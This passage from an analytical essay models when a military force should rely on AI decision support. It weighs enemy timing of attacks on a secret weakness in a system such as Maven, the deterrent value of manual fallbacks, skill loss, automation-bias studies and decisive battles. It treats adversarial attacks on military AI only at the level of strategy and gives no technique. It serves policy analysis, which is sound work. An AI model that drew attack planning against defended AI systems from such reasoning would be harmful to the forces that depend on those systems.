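Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out how long such an enemy should wait. Their attacker knows of a secret weakness in an opponent's computers and may lose access to it by using it. The stakes vary from year to year like rolls of a die, from 1 to 6. If the weakness has only a 10% chance of surviving an unused year, the attacker should use it at once, however low the stakes. If the weakness is certain to survive until used, and has an even chance of surviving each use, the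 attacker should wait for a 4 or higher.

Wars matter far more than ordinary years, so a better set of stakes might be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With those, by the same formula, the attacker should wait for 16 or 32. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low.

They think China made the opposite mistake in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within days. But because China acted in a minor crisis, Japan, the United States and other countries that depended on it had time to invest in supplies from elsewhere, and China could not use the threat again.

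This reasoning gives some support to the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. An attack prepared against one model may not work on the next, so an enemy has less reason to save it for a war. But a weakness in Maven itself, or the lack of a fallback, could last much longer than any one model.

Estimating how long a secret weakness will last is difficult. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers an alternative model with fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

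### Dependence makes an attack more worthwhile

An enemy that disables the system takes W − F points from the force, which is 40 points when the system is new and 100 after six years of decline. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time and the enemy loses the equivalent of 45 points by attacking, mostly because the attack reveals a secret weakness. The attack is then worthwhile only if W − F is above 75.

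For the first three and a half years, the enemy does not attack the system, the force averages about 139, and fielding the system would look like a success. Then F drops below 65, the attack becomes worthwhile, and the average falls to 95, below N.

With a fallback, W − F is only 50, too little to make the attack worthwhile for the enemy. The force averages about 134 and benefits from its fallback without ever using it. But the fallback deters the attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a force might want to hold some of its manual drills where the enemy can see them.

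Some published models also have the attacker respond to the defender's choices. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) calculates the chance of an attack instead of assuming it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which attacker and defender both invest in AI. When the defender uses more AI, the attacker has more to gain from undermining it, so at first the attacker invests more too. If the defence becomes strong enough, the attacker may cut back.

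Bono's model is more optimistic than the base case here about what happens when the defender's AI fails. For any given level of attack, the worst an attacker can do is cancel the AI's contribution, which leaves the defender where it would have been without AI, so F never falls below N. That is reasonable for a security team that adds AI and changes nothing else, but not for a headquarters that has sent 80 people away.

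The models of skill loss have the opposite gap, because they leave out the enemy. In one simulation by Park and colleagues, AI that failed at random a quarter of the time left people with 2.7 times as much skill as AI that never failed, because each failure made them practise. People would not get that practice if an enemy saved its attack for a war.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an older rule for deciding, from costs and probabilities, whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. It assumes a fault is equally likely whichever one is watching. A military can't assume that, because its choice of system affects what an enemy will attack. None of these models includes both a force that loses its skills and an enemy that chooses when to attack.

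### When one battle decides the war

Averages are a fair guide for a force that fights many battles and can recover from a bad one, but they can mislead badly if a single battle decides the war.

Suppose a force needs a score of 80 to avoid defeat. Without AI it scores 100 and always holds. With AI, no fallback and a p of 0.2, it averages 120 but loses the war one time in five. With a fallback it scores either 135 or 85, both enough to hold. If a stronger enemy raised the required score to 120, the force would always lose without AI and would win four times out of five with it. The weaker enemy is therefore a reason to refuse AI without a fallback and the stronger enemy is a reason to accept it, even though the average score is the same against both.

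Armstrong (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, reached a similar conclusion about missile battles between ships. The weaker fleet should seek battles with uncertain outcomes, since it might win by luck, and the stronger fleet should seek predictable ones.

In one of Armstrong's examples, each side has six ships. Each ship fires four missiles and can stop two, and two hits put a ship out of action. If these numbers are fixed, 12 missiles get through on each side and both fleets are destroyed. When he lets the hits and damage vary, each fleet has something left in a little under half of the battles. Analysts have long argued about whether combat simulations should include chance, according to *The stochastic versus deterministic argument for combat simulations* (2000).

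By this logic, the United States should be warier of fragile AI than Ukraine is, at least against opponents it could beat without the AI. China, in a war over Taiwan, is less clearly such an opponent.

### Wrong output that nobody notices

The F of 40 assumes an outage, which the staff can see. Wrong output can do more damage. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated control system. Some worked with an aid that was right every time until it suddenly disappeared or gave wrong advice. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more.

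*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect among 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

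In a war, F could be negative. A force that does nothing scores zero, so one that attacks its own side or starts a second war scores below zero. If unnoticed wrong output brings F down to −60, the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A fallback doesn't help if nobody knows to switch to it, and its cost lowers the limit slightly further, to 0.18. Against this kind of failure, the force would do better to spend the money on an independent check of the AI's output, although people who practise the manual method may also be better at spotting mistakes.

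A small benefit makes wrong output harder to justify. In *Automation*, a study for NASA, Skitka found that people with an automated aid were about 89% accurate, compared with 84% for people without one, but the aid also caused them to miss some events. With that five-point gain, a failure that left people 20 points below their unaided accuracy would lower the limit to 0.2.

### What the formula leaves out

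The formula leaves out what units learn from using a system. If learning raises W by five points a year while F falls by ten, the limit is about 0.65 after three years and 0.54 after six, compared with 0.57 and 0.4 without learning. Users may also discover how the system fails and prepare for it, which would raise F.

The formula also leaves out how long a failure lasts and counts every failure as total. If half the failures are partial and leave the force at 90, the average F is 65 and the limit rises from 0.4 to 0.53.

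The formula covers only one headquarters. The limit would be higher if an army also counted the new work done by the 80 people who left the hypothetical headquarters.

W and F may not be independent either. Some researchers believe in a "lumberjack effect": the more a machine does for people, the better they perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* against critics who question whether it applies in complex real-world settings. If it does apply there, an upgrade might raise W to 160 and lower F to 20. The limit would rise slightly, to 0.43, but the force would lose 140 points to a successful attack instead of 100.

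Nobody can measure p before a war, but judging whether it is likely to be above or below the limit is easier than estimating its exact value. The force can measure W in exercises with the AI and F in exercises without it. It has to measure N before the system arrives, because after a few years the force may have no units left that work the old way.
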